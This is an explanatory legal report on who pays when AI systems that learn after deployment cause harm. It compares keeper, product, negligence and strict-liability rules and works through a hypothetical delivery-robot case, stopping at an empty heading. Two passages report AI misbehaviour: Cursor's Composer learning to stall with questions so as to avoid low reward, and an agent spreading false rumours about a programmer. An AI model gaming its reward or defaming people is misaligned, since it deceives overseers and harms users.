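# Liability for harm from AI systems that keep learning after deployment

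## How a system changes after release, and what liability law asks

Some AI systems keep changing after release because they learn from their users, their surroundings or other systems. Sometimes what they learn is harmful, and someone gets hurt. Who should pay is a question of tort law, the part of private law that lets an injured person claim compensation for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. A court could take one of four main approaches. It could treat the business that uses the system like the keeper of an animal, who is liable for the harm the animal does. It could hold the company that made the system liable for a defective product. It could hold whoever was careless liable, or it could make whoever runs the system pay even if they were not careless.

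The choice depends partly on how the system changed. "Learning" can refer to several processes, which differ in who starts them, who can observe them and how hard they are to undo.

### Five ways behaviour can change

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. For most of today's language models, this adjustment stops before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators test the same fixed model that users get, and nothing users type changes its weights.

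Makers do replace these frozen models from time to time. Updates to GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, are an ordinary example. For one version of the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions, GitHub filtered weak samples out of the training data, used larger models to produce data for a smaller one, and retuned the training settings. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub credits user feedback with driving successive models, but its staff decide what the next version should be better at.

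Post-release learning differs in that the change in behaviour lasts and comes from data gathered while the system is in use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this by updating the model's weights. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how users' reactions train it. The method is reinforcement learning, which scores each action and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In the paper's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's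 engineers set the scores, and the model learns through training which behaviour earns high ones. They need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the technique to Composer, its model for writing and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are good. The tests can miss problems. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not get a bad score for code it never wrote. Staff discovered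 this by monitoring the model in use.

Scheduled retraining works on the same principle at a slower, regular pace, often for a single business customer. Morph, which trains models on a customer's own traffic, ships a new version every week once it passes the company's tests. Customers can download the weights, or pay less to leave them with Morph and never see them. Microsoft gives its customers more control. Users of its Foundry platform can now apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data, while Foundry runs the computing (Dotson, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, 2026). The customer's experts can also rate records of what an AI agent did, and the ratings feed into further improvement. A business that does this is training the model as well as using it, which matters a good deal when a court has to decide who caused a change.

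A system with stored memory keeps notes while its weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) paired frozen models with an external memory that reduces each task to plain-language rules, based on verdicts of success or failure or on later corrections. On the first trial, the models did no better than they did without memory. Their success rates rose as the memory filled, while the versions without memory stayed flat. The two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, also each beat their own baseline when given the other's notes, so lessons can transfer between models from different makers. Among commercial products, OpenAI's ChatGPT can recall a user's name from earlier chats. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps a memory across sessions and sends messages on its user's behalf. Such notes accumulate as people use the system,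 with no fixed schedule.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count memory as continual learning, because the weights do not move. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* takes the wider view that any durable change drawn from use counts, wherever the system keeps it. For liability the wider view makes more sense. What injures people is behaviour, and a broken leg is the same leg whether its cause sat in the weights or in a text file. (Where the change sits does matter for the repair.)

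Within one session, a model such as Anthropic's Claude works from the text of that session, called its context window, and its answers can shift with every message. Without a memory feature, as Wilf-Townsend explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), nothing carries over once the session ends. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The model's answers can still gradually become harmful during a long session, but the change does not last, so it does not count as post-release learning.

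| Change | Who starts it | Who can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | The maker | The maker in full; everyone else through release notes and behaviour | The maker |
| Weights updated from use | The maker, who runs the loop; users supply the data, mostly without thinking about it | The maker, through tests and usage figures; users see only the behaviour | The maker, by restoring an earlier version |
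| Scheduled retraining | The maker or a training company, or a deployer who switches it on | Whoever runs the training and the tests | Whoever keeps the earlier versions; Morph gives its customers a one-click rollback |
| Stored memory | Everyday use, once someone has turned the feature on | Anyone with access to the store, since the notes are usually plain text | Anyone who can delete the entry |
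| Temporary context | The user, message by message | The user, and anyone who keeps a log | The user, by opening a new session |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Morph's one-click rollback doesn't solve this problem, because it restores a whole earlier version instead of removing only the harmful pattern. It also discards everything useful the system has learned since, and it helps only if somebody knows which version was the last good one.

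Researchers are working on designs that make updates easier to withdraw. One popular technique, described in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, adds small layers of new weights on top of a frozen model, and these layers can in principle be removed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) keeps each update in a separate file that the model's owner can subtract, and its method wrote 83–99% of a set of real facts into published models. A driving style that a machine has picked up over months is harder to isolate than a fact, and subtracting the file that contains it would still remove everything else in the file.

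Temporary context and ordinary updates are everywhere, and memory features are common, but few systems learn by changing their weights. S&P Global (2026) notes that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights in use, and Cursor's engineers called their approach unusual because most providers release a new model only every few months. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend could find no lab that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. Narrower products are adopting such learning faster. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a feature from the machine-vision company MVTec that continually adapts a factory's image-recognition models as production changes.

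Legal writers do not always make these distinctions. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, would limit the EU's rule on products that learn to "generative AI", by which he means systems that keep learning from their environment. The label is a poor fit because most generative systems do not change their weights that way, and some systems that do, such as a factory camera, may not generate anything.

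### The people in a claim

The maker (EU law says "manufacturer") develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or shop, puts the system to use in its own activity. The user, often the deployer's employee or customer, gives the system instructions or works with its output. A bystander has no dealings with the system until it harms them, and usually has no contract under which to claim.

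The system itself is not on the list because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Yao reports that California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how learning muddles these roles. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance trade. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but is probably the person least able to notice or prevent it. The developer understands the technology best and no longer controls what its model has become. Wilf-Townsend presented this as a problem for a future in which models learn from ordinary use. Foundry's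 customers can already train models on their own data, which is a step toward that future.

### What the injured person has to show

Every claim raises the same questions: who owed the injured person a duty and what it was, what went wrong, what caused the harm, and which losses the law compensates. Three terms are central to the answers. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. A product has a defect if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect.

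Product liability is strict but still requires a defect, which makes it less generous to claimants than "strict" suggests. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues summarise the rule under the EU's 1985 directive, since replaced by a new one, in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. The claimant did not have to show that the producer was careless, but did have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

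The duty a defendant owed depends on the liability rule. Negligence requires reasonable care, which usually involves foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. Foreseeability is harder to apply when a system keeps learning, because the system may come to cause harm in a way that, according to Yao, the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

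Learning also makes it harder to identify what went wrong. The fault may lie in the original training, in what the system learned later, or in the interaction between them. Koch and colleagues argued that a victim should not have to prove whether a flaw was there from the start or came with a later software update, and the argument seems at least as strong for a flaw the product acquired through its own learning. The injured person is the least likely to have earlier versions of the system to compare.

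The same shortage of evidence makes causation hard to prove. Yao proposes making the log of the interaction between person and system the main evidence, so that a court can find the point at which events went beyond what anyone had authorised. That works well for an agent that overspends in a single afternoon. When behaviour shifts over months, a court would also need someone to have kept a record of how the system changed.

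Product liability typically covers bodily injury and property damage. It often excludes purely emotional harm and financial loss that involves neither injury nor property damage. Koch and colleagues noted that the 1985 directive covered neither of these excluded losses. The clients who faced discrimination in the insurance example might therefore have had no product liability claim, even if the defect was clear.

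### The delivery robot

An invented case helps compare the competing rules. A maker sells a grocer delivery robots that can learn from their work, and the grocer chooses to switch that feature on. The fleet then updates its driving every night using the day's trips. This is scheduled retraining, chosen by the deployer. The maker can still send updates to the robots.

Pedestrians tend to step aside when a robot edges forward. The robot gets through sooner, so the nightly update reinforces this behaviour. Over five months, the usual distance at which a robot passes a pedestrian falls from 0.8 metres to 0.3. That is about three millimetres a night, too little to notice from one day to the next. Near-contacts recorded in the robots' log rise from 2 to 9 per 1,000 trips over the same period, but nobody at the grocer or the maker reads the log.

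In the sixth month, a robot knocks down a pedestrian, who loses 60,000 euros because of the injury. Monitoring the fleet would have cost 2,000 euros a year and would have cut the yearly chance of such an injury from 10% to 4%.

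## The deployer as keeper: what the law of animals would require

The grocer in the robot case bought the machines, sends them out every day and switched on the feature through which they learned to crowd people, though nobody at the grocer asked for that habit. Owners of dogs and horses have been in roughly this position for centuries, and courts and legislatures have worked out in some detail when an owner has to pay for the harm. Several writers on AI would apply these rules to the deployer and treat it as a keeper.

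Animal statutes don't cover machines, so a legislature would have to extend one to them, or a court would have to apply one by analogy. The choice of statute would matter a great deal, because the rules differ on whether the keeper must have known of the danger and whether a careful keeper escapes liability. Those two points decide most cases in which a system learns its dangerous behavior in use.

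### The English statute

England's *Animals Act 1971* classifies animals by species. A species is dangerous if it meets two conditions. People must not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands, and its fully grown animals must be likely to do severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do must be likely to be severe. Lord Nicholls gave the tiger as an example in the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the leading case on the Act. Horses can weigh half a tonne and do great harm, but they are not a dangerous species because people in Britain commonly keep them.

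Under section 2(1), the keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it causes. Having taken every precaution is no defence, nor is a sincere belief that the tiger was tame. *Street on Torts*, an Oxford University Press textbook, notes that a keeper can be liable even for an animal that never escaped control.

Domesticated animals come under section 2(2), where the claimant has to prove three things:

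1. The damage was of a kind the animal was likely to cause if nobody restrained it, or any damage it caused was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or normally has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics. If an employee had charge of the animal, what the employee knew counts too.

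The High Court's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022) is a good guide to how judges read these conditions. A loose mare collided with a taxi on the A3 at night and landed through its roof, leaving an 18-year-old passenger with a severe brain injury. The judge explained that "likely" means "reasonably to be expected", and that a court must assess this looking forward rather than reasoning backwards from the fact that somebody was badly hurt.

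The mare lived in a herd at another woman's retirement yard, but her owner accepted that she was a keeper simply because she owned the mare. A person can also become an animal's keeper by possessing it. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024), a law firm's note on an appeal, explains that possession now means active control at the time of the accident. The defendants in that case had sometimes brought the horse in during bad weather as a favour to the claimant, and the court did not think this made them its keepers.

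Two smaller rules in the Act would suit software well. A person who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Under the same rule, a user who set an AI agent running and forgot about it would remain its keeper. A person who takes an animal in to stop it doing damage, or to return it, does not become its keeper by doing so. This rule would protect a security researcher who contained a runaway agent.

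The defences are narrow. A keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the injured person's own fault, or if that person voluntarily accepted the risk. The keeper also has a defence against some trespassers. Employees are not treated as voluntarily accepting the risks of their job, so a warehouse worker would keep a claim that someone who took the same risk for excitement would lose. If the injured person was only partly to blame, the court can reduce the compensation.

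### What a keeper has to know

Late one night in August 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. Nobody found out what. The horses broke through the fencing and fled for about a mile to a main road, where one of them ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. According to the 2001 appeal judgment published by BAILII, another of the horses had hit a car going the other way shortly before.

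The trial judge rejected the claim that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had fenced the field carelessly, and Mirvahedy did not appeal on that point. The remaining question was whether the horse's keeper was strictly liable under section 2(2) even though the horse had behaved as any badly frightened horse would. The Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported that the judges held the keeper liable by three votes to two.

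Lord Nicholls saw sensible policy on both sides. Perhaps people who choose to keep an animal they know is dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk, or perhaps everyone should put up with the ordinary risks of common animals as part of the give and take of life. He thought the choice belonged to Parliament, and decided the case on the wording. Behaviour satisfies the second condition if it is abnormal for the species, or if it is normal for the species but appears only in special circumstances, such as terror.

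The trial judge had complained that this catches nearly everything, since one can always find something particular about the circumstances. Lord Nicholls accepted much of the complaint, but offered a cow as a counterexample. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the injury will probably be severe, because cows are heavy. They are heavy all the time, though, so the danger does not come from anything unusual about the cow or its circumstances, and the keeper is not strictly liable. (The robot case will need this cow later.)

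Later judges have found other limits. In *Schoultz*, the judge rejected counsel's argument that any level of fear in a horse would be enough. She discussed *Clark v Bowlt* (2006), in which a ridden horse moved into a passing car without being seriously frightened. The Court of Appeal called it an unlikely mischance and found nobody liable.

The third condition, knowledge, matters most for machines that learn, and it is easier to meet than it looks. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* describes a 2007 ruling in which the Court of Appeal held that it was enough for the keeper to know that horses in general tend, at certain times, to behave as this one did, even if the keeper knew of no earlier occasion when this horse had done so.

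*Ford v Seymour-Williams*, which the Court of Appeal heard in November 2021, shows a limit on strict liability. A horse reared and fell on its rider, who was severely injured and sued on strict liability alone. The horse had reared because of a cardiovascular event. Weightmans' *Court of Appeal provides useful guidance given for horse owners* reports that the trial judge dismissed the claim because the keeper had not known of that circumstance. The appeal also failed. *Court of Appeal provides welcome confirmation on the Animals Act 1971* (Jeffs, 2022) explains that a keeper must have some knowledge that the animal may normally behave as it did in those circumstances. The court said that this went "no way near" a requirement of negligence.

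Claimants also have to prove that the characteristic existed and caused the damage. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) covers *Boyd v Hughes*, where someone who fell from a horse could prove neither and lost. A person hit by a delivery robot may well be better placed to prove this, because the robot, unlike a horse, may have recorded why it moved.

### The American, German and French rules

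American common law similarly distinguishes wild animals from domestic ones. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) gives the example of a pet called Fang that kills the neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the owner pays, even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may well have to show that the owner knew about its "dangerous propensities".

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes the owner or possessor of an animal strictly liable if he or she "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and if the harm results from those tendencies. The word "abnormal" makes this rule narrower than the English one after *Mirvahedy*. If a horse in the United States bolts as frightened horses do, its owner would normally face only a negligence claim.

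People often call the knowledge requirement the "one free bite" rule, on the theory that a dog's owner learns of the danger when it first bites someone. The name is a little misleading, because an owner whose dog has growled and lunged at visitors for months already has reason to know of the danger and may be liable for the first bite.

Many states have dropped the requirement for dogs. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, the owner is liable to anyone the dog bites in a public place, regardless of the dog's past behavior or what the owner knew. That statute covers only bites, so it doesn't apply when a dog knocks someone over. Minnesota's statute applies when a dog "attacks or injures" a person without provocation.

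German law treats animals differently depending on their use. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, a keeper is liable for injury and property damage that the animal causes, and the claimant need not prove knowledge or carelessness. In 1908 the legislature added an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, business or livelihood. Their keepers are not liable if they prove that they supervised the animal with proper care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care. The owner of a pet poodle is therefore strictly liable, while a farmer whose cattle cause damage can try to prove that they were properly fenced in. Section 834 gives the same defence to anyone who takes on the animal's supervision by contract.

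France has the simplest rule. Article 1243 of its Civil Code makes the owner of an animal, or the person using it, liable for the damage it does, whether it was in that person's custody or had strayed or escaped. Taking care is no defence, so the keeper must show an outside cause, such as an unforeseeable and irresistible event, or the victim's own fault. French lawyers need the animal analogy less than others do, because their code also has a general rule on liability for things in a person's custody.

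### The case for treating deployers as keepers

The best-known proposal is in *Robots as Animals* (2009), where Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu wrote that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine "should be held liable for the negligent ...", much as the owner of a domesticated animal is. John Danaher quotes the passage in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) and explains the reasoning. Even the best horse trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, and we do not excuse the trainer for that reason. Similarly, even the best programmer cannot fully predict what an autonomous robot will do.

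"Negligent supervision" is a form of fault, although the title suggests strict liability. In *Liability in Robotics* (2010), Kelley, Schaerer and two colleagues moved towards classifying robots as dangerous or safe. They took dangerous dogs as their model and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for dangerous robots.

Scherer also wanted to sort systems by risk. Autonomous weapons might be treated like wild animals, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. Learning after release makes a safety record less reassuring. The robots that passed pedestrians at 0.8 metres in the first month had an excellent record, but by the sixth month learning had changed how they passed pedestrians. Fang the wolf's years of good behaviour don't count in law because a tame wolf may not stay tame. There is a case for applying the same rule to any physically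 powerful system that keeps learning, though not to a harmless device such as a thermostat.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (July 2026), Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock rates AI agents by how dangerous they are and how domesticated they are, meaning how firmly they are tied to someone who controls them and can be held responsible. Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a discount that the airline did not want to honour, is a Pomeranian because the harm was small and the owner was obvious. Military AI is a pitbull because it is dangerous but has a clear owner. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code is a fox. An ownerless agent capable of emptying someone's crypto wallet would be a wolf.

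Weinstock says that a person bitten by a wolf has no one to sue, while Scherer says that the owner of a wolf always pays for the harm it does. Both are right, because strict liability for wild animals helps only the victims of animals that somebody keeps. Any keeper rule for AI would likewise help only victims who can find a keeper. Weinstock suggests identification similar to a dog collar, so that a banking website, for example, could turn away any agent that did not identify its owner. Victims could then identify the last keeper, who would remain liable if the English rule for animals applied to AI.

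*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) draws most directly on an actual statute. The paper is mainly about crimes that AI agents might commit, and it proposes a new law, based on the Animals Act, that would treat the user as the agent's keeper. A court would ask whether the user knew that the agent belonged to a "dangerous species". That might mean an agent with known criminal features, one without safeguards, or an openly available model that nobody had tested by trying to make it misbehave. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be responsible for the resulting harm.

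Krook notes that if an agent has never misbehaved before and its misbehaviour is random and sporadic, its user has no way of knowing that it is dangerous. This difficulty arises because the proposal conflates the Act's two routes to liability. The keeper's knowledge matters under section 2(2), which covers animals such as horses and dogs, but, as Lord Nicholls stressed, it is irrelevant under section 2(1), which covers dangerous species such as tigers. A legislature that wanted to treat some AI agents like tigers could list the dangerous types and make their users liable regardless of what they knew.

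The list would be hard to draw up, though. The Act classifies a species by what its fully grown animals are normally like, which works because animals such as tigers change little once they mature. A system that keeps learning has no equivalent stage, so a type that seemed too safe to list at deployment might later become dangerous enough to belong on it.

The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, drew a more cautious conclusion. In its response to the European Commission, Koch and colleagues observed that an animal's bad behaviour may result from many things its keeper did over time, for instance during training, and that a victim often cannot single out one wrongful act. Animals also sometimes act outside their training. Many European systems therefore presume that the keeper was careless unless the keeper proves otherwise. This should be harder to prove when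 the animal is more dangerous.

They recommended much the same for AI. They thought full strict liability went too far, because most AI is not inherently dangerous and the risk depends on where and how much people use it. Requiring victims to prove fault would burden them too heavily, because they usually cannot see inside the system. Presumed fault was a middle course that, they argued, would adapt as the technology changed. To avoid liability, a defendant would have to show that it did everything one could reasonably expect given what people knew at the time. Even then, they wanted lawmakers to use such presumptions cautiously, for example where proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or costly.

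The victim of a system that learns after release faces the same difficulty, because no single nightly update to the robots was the wrongful one. A rule that starts from the whole history of supervision suits this kind of harm better than a rule that requires finding one bad decision.

### Animals have no maker

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the analogy in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018). They agree that somebody should be liable when a robot does harm, but they argue that people create robots entirely and understand their circuitry completely. Human coders wrote the software, and even a robot that learns depends on designers for its initial set-up and on trainers afterwards. An animal's owner only trains a creature that people did not design. In their view, strict liability and negligence apply to robots because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of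 unpredictability", not because they resemble animals.

Danaher doubts that anyone has this complete knowledge. Teams build robots from other people's parts and programs, and some of the software is opaque even to its designers. Knowledge also doesn't create responsibility by itself. Scientists have mapped the genome and neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do. Domesticated animals are also less natural than the objection assumes, because breeders have shaped them over many generations. The analogy is useful against a manufacturer or owner who pleads that the robot acted autonomously, since horses act autonomously and their owners still pay for the harm they cause.

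Danaher seems right about knowledge, and the objection is weaker now on that point because nobody writes the weights of a modern model line by line. But Johnson and Verdicchio have a point that the reply doesn't answer. When a horse causes harm, there is usually no one worth suing except its keeper, and animal law developed accordingly. In the grocer's case, there is also the company that designed the learning process, which rewarded robots for getting through sooner. No breeder has that kind of influence over what a horse learns in its sixth month with a new owner.

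This is a reason not to make the keeper the only defendant, but a weaker reason to release the keeper from liability. Cars also have manufacturers, yet some European countries hold a car's keeper strictly liable, as Koch and colleagues point out. If the car was defective, the victim can choose to claim against the keeper or the manufacturer. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves accept that people who buy robots may influence them through training, and the harm in this report's robot case arose from that period of training.

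The keeper is harder to identify when the system runs on someone else's computers. A programmer who uses Cursor's Tab model neither owns it nor controls its weights. If the keeper is whoever owns or actively controls the system, the keeper is Cursor, which is also the maker. A business that has Morph retrain a model every week might be a keeper if it downloads the weights but not if it leaves them with Morph, although the model would behave identically. The idea of a keeper works well for a robot that a grocer can lock in a shed, but the keeper of hosted software often turns out to be its maker, and the animal analogy then adds little.

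### Species, individuals and copies

If a court did apply the English rule to a robot, it would have to decide whether crowding pedestrians is a trait of the species or of the individual. The answer depends on how broadly the court defines the species, and the Act does little to settle that, since its definition of "species" includes sub-species and varieties. A robot that passes people at 0.3 metres is abnormal compared with delivery robots in general, but it may be entirely typical of robots of the same model that have learning switched on and work among people who step aside.

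Under *Mirvahedy*, the second condition is met whether the habit is typical of the model or particular to one fleet. The difference affects what the keeper must know. If the habit is typical of the model, the keeper need only know that such robots tend to have it, even if its own robots have never misbehaved, but if the habit is particular to one fleet, the keeper must know that the fleet has it.

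The same question has the opposite effect in the United States, where strict liability covers tendencies abnormal for the animal's category. If every robot of a model learns to crowd people, a defendant can argue that crowding is normal for its category and that the claimant must prove negligence. The strict liability claim therefore weakens as the dangerous habit becomes more widespread. That is tolerable for horses, whose habits are familiar, but makes little sense for a new product whose habits people have had little time to learn.

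Copies further complicate the question of what a deployer knows. When one Labrador bites a postman, other Labrador owners learn almost nothing about their own dogs. But if one copy of a frozen model does something dangerous, that is evidence about every copy, because they all have the same weights and would probably do the same in the same situation. Learning weakens this inference because copies that start out identical diverge as they take in different data. The grocer's robots share a nightly update, so a near-contact involving one of them is good evidence about the whole fleet. A pharmacy in another city that uses the same model learns only that the learning process can produce this habit.

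Krook runs into a similar problem in asking whether the law could punish AI agents themselves. If the law punishes a single instance, the user can open a new chat window and carry on, but punishing the model also punishes instances that did nothing wrong. Notice is easier to handle than punishment, because warning a keeper whose system turns out to be harmless does little damage.

Under the English statute, the first incident would not put every keeper on notice. The third condition depends on what the particular keeper, or an employee in charge, actually knew, so an accident in another city counts only once somebody has told them about it. If the maker warned all its customers, each would then know what the model tends to do, and a customer who left the learning feature on would be in the position of someone keeping an animal with a known vice. The maker is the only party likely to hear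 about incidents from every customer, but the keeper rule gives it no incentive to pass them on.

### Logs, pauses and the off switch

The keeper of a learning system can often compare its behaviour this month with last month's, or restore the version from five months ago, while a horse's owner can do neither. One might conclude that animals are a poor model because their keepers have so much less control.

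Danaher discusses a demonstration in which the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a bull's charge using a radio controller and electrodes in its brain. The law could require everyone who owns a dangerous animal to use something similar. It doesn't, and Danaher thinks the main reason is probably that we would find it cruel. How much control we demand of a keeper therefore depends partly on what we think we owe the animal.

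Few people think a delivery robot has any interest in being left alone, though Danaher is more open than most to the idea that some future robot might. If the law limits what it demands of animal keepers because some forms of control would be cruel, that reason doesn't apply to robots, and the law can require their keepers to log, pause and restore them routinely. The difference between robots and animals then supports a more demanding keeper rule for robots.

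The English knowledge requirement is a poor fit for AI systems that keep learning, because it rewards a keeper for not looking. A deployer who learns of a system's bad habit from the logs becomes strictly liable for the harm that follows, so it may avoid that liability by leaving them unread. The problem is small with dogs, since it is hard to live with a vicious dog and not notice. But a company can easily miss a fleet's behaviour shifting by millimetres, and might even arrange not to notice. Negligence law could still hold such a company liable, but the claimant would then have to prove carelessness, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

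Presumed fault avoids this. Under the approach that Koch and colleagues favour, a deployer has a defence if it read its log and acted on it, but not if it left the log unread. They also support duties to keep logs and disclose them. Their argument for the presumption is partly aimed at designers and producers, whom they consider best able to build in safeguards, so their version of the animal parallel extends beyond the deployer.

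The German exception works in a similar way, and at first sight it looks too generous, because nearly every commercial deployer uses AI for its business. If a working robot is like a working horse, then hospitals, shops and delivery firms could all rely on the exception, and full strict liability would fall mainly on hobbyists. That seems backwards, since businesses run more machines and can insure them more easily. The exception was a concession to people who needed animals to make a living, and that reason does not obviously extend to a supermarket chain.

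A deployer that is allowed to plead the exception must still prove that it supervised the system properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. A deployer that kept good logs and read them regularly could often do so, but one that switched on a learning feature and never checked the results could not. The exception would excuse most commercial deployers only if most of them supervised their systems properly, and a legislature might be content with that result.

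### The robot case under three laws

Assume that each country has extended its animal rules to learning machines, and that the injured pedestrian sues the grocer.

In England the grocer is a keeper because it owns the robots. The maker can send updates, but it is not a keeper because it had no active control of the robot when the accident happened, and possession requires such control after *Bull v Helps*. A small delivery robot is unlikely to count as a dangerous species, so the claim falls under section 2(2).

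To meet the first two conditions, the pedestrian should rely on the likelihood of a collision, which the learned habit increased. A heavy machine is likely to cause severe injury if it hits someone, but a robot, like Lord Nicholls's cow, is heavy all the time, so the severity does not come from the habit. Near-contacts rose from 2 to 9 per 1,000 trips as the robots moved closer, so if nothing else changed, about seven in every nine are due to the habit. Whether an injury with a yearly chance of 10% is "reasonably to be expected" is open to argument, but a court could well decide that it is if the robot passed people at 0.3 metres several times a day.

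The claim probably fails because the grocer didn't know enough about the robots' behavior. Nobody there had read the log. The grocer knew that the robots learned, but after *Ford* it would be liable only if it also had some knowledge that they tend to crowd people in these conditions, and nothing suggests that it did. The grocer would be liable if the manual had warned that robots may learn to pass too close and the manager had read it, or if the employee in charge of the robots had noticed them brushing past people and told nobody.

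American common law gives the pedestrian a somewhat better chance. The near-contacts are the equivalent of a dog's growls, and the grocer's own machines had recorded them. The pedestrian can argue that a company with this information had "reason to know". The grocer will answer that the phrase does not include a duty to investigate, and that a company cannot infer anything from records it has not opened. It will add that the habit is normal for this model. A court could decide for either side. Under a statute like Minnesota's, with "robot" in place of "dog", there would be little to dispute. The robot injured someone who had not provoked it, so the grocer would owe the 60,000 euros.

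In Germany the pedestrian should win. Section 833 has no knowledge requirement, so the grocer has to rely on the exception for working animals. It cannot prove proper supervision, because it did not supervise the robots' behaviour at all, and monitoring would have cost only 2,000 euros a year. It could also escape liability by proving that the accident would have happened even with monitoring, but the burden of proof is on the grocer. Monitoring would have cut the yearly chance of such an injury from 10% to 4%, so about four in ten of these accidents would have happened anyway, which is well short of proof.

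None of these rules makes the maker liable, though it built the learning process and could have sent the robots a correction on any night of those five months. To recover damages from the maker, the pedestrian must rely on product liability law.

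## The maker's liability in the European Union: defects that arise through learning

Suppose the pedestrian sues the robots' maker in a European Union country. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must provide, so the pedestrian would sue under a German or Hungarian statute, for example. Liability is still strict under the new directive, but a court must also consider how the product's ability to learn has affected its safety.

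### Why the maker?

The grocer only turned the feature on. The maker had decided what the robots would learn from and what would count as success, and once people began stepping aside, the habit was almost certain to follow. The maker could also have stopped it with an update that set a minimum passing distance. A grocer can turn the feature off but is unlikely to know how to change what it rewards. The German government's bill to implement the directive, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, gives the same general reason for concentrating liability on makers, namely that they are usually best able to avoid defects.

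If makers were not liable for defects that arise through learning, a company could also sell an unfinished machine, let it learn the rest from customers, and be liable only for the product as shipped. The more a product learned after the sale, the less its maker would owe, and injured people would have to work out which business had taught it the harmful behaviour.

The maker did not choose the pavement, the pedestrians or the data. That is a good reason for the maker and the grocer to share the cost of compensation, which they can arrange in their contract. It is a weaker reason to reject the pedestrian's claim against the maker, and article 15 of the directive stops a maker from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

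### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product in Article 4, settling a question lawyers had argued over for years under the 1985 directive. Courts use the recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, to interpret the articles, though a recital cannot create a rule by itself. Recital 13 covers AI systems whether they run on a device, over a network or as a hosted service, and it treats their developers as manufacturers. Cursor's Tab model is therefore a product, even though its users never hold a copy.

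Izquierdo Grau reads the directive more narrowly, as covering an AI system only if it forms part of a machine or device. That would exclude a chatbot offered as an online service. This reading is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which expressly includes standalone software and software as a service.

A chatbot's maker has a better argument, which is that information is not a product. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to rely on the *Krone* judgment, where the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make the newspaper that printed it defective. That judgment might help the maker of a chatbot that has learned to give dangerous medical advice, but it would not help the maker of a robot that collides with people, because the robot does harm by moving.

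### When learned behaviour is a defect

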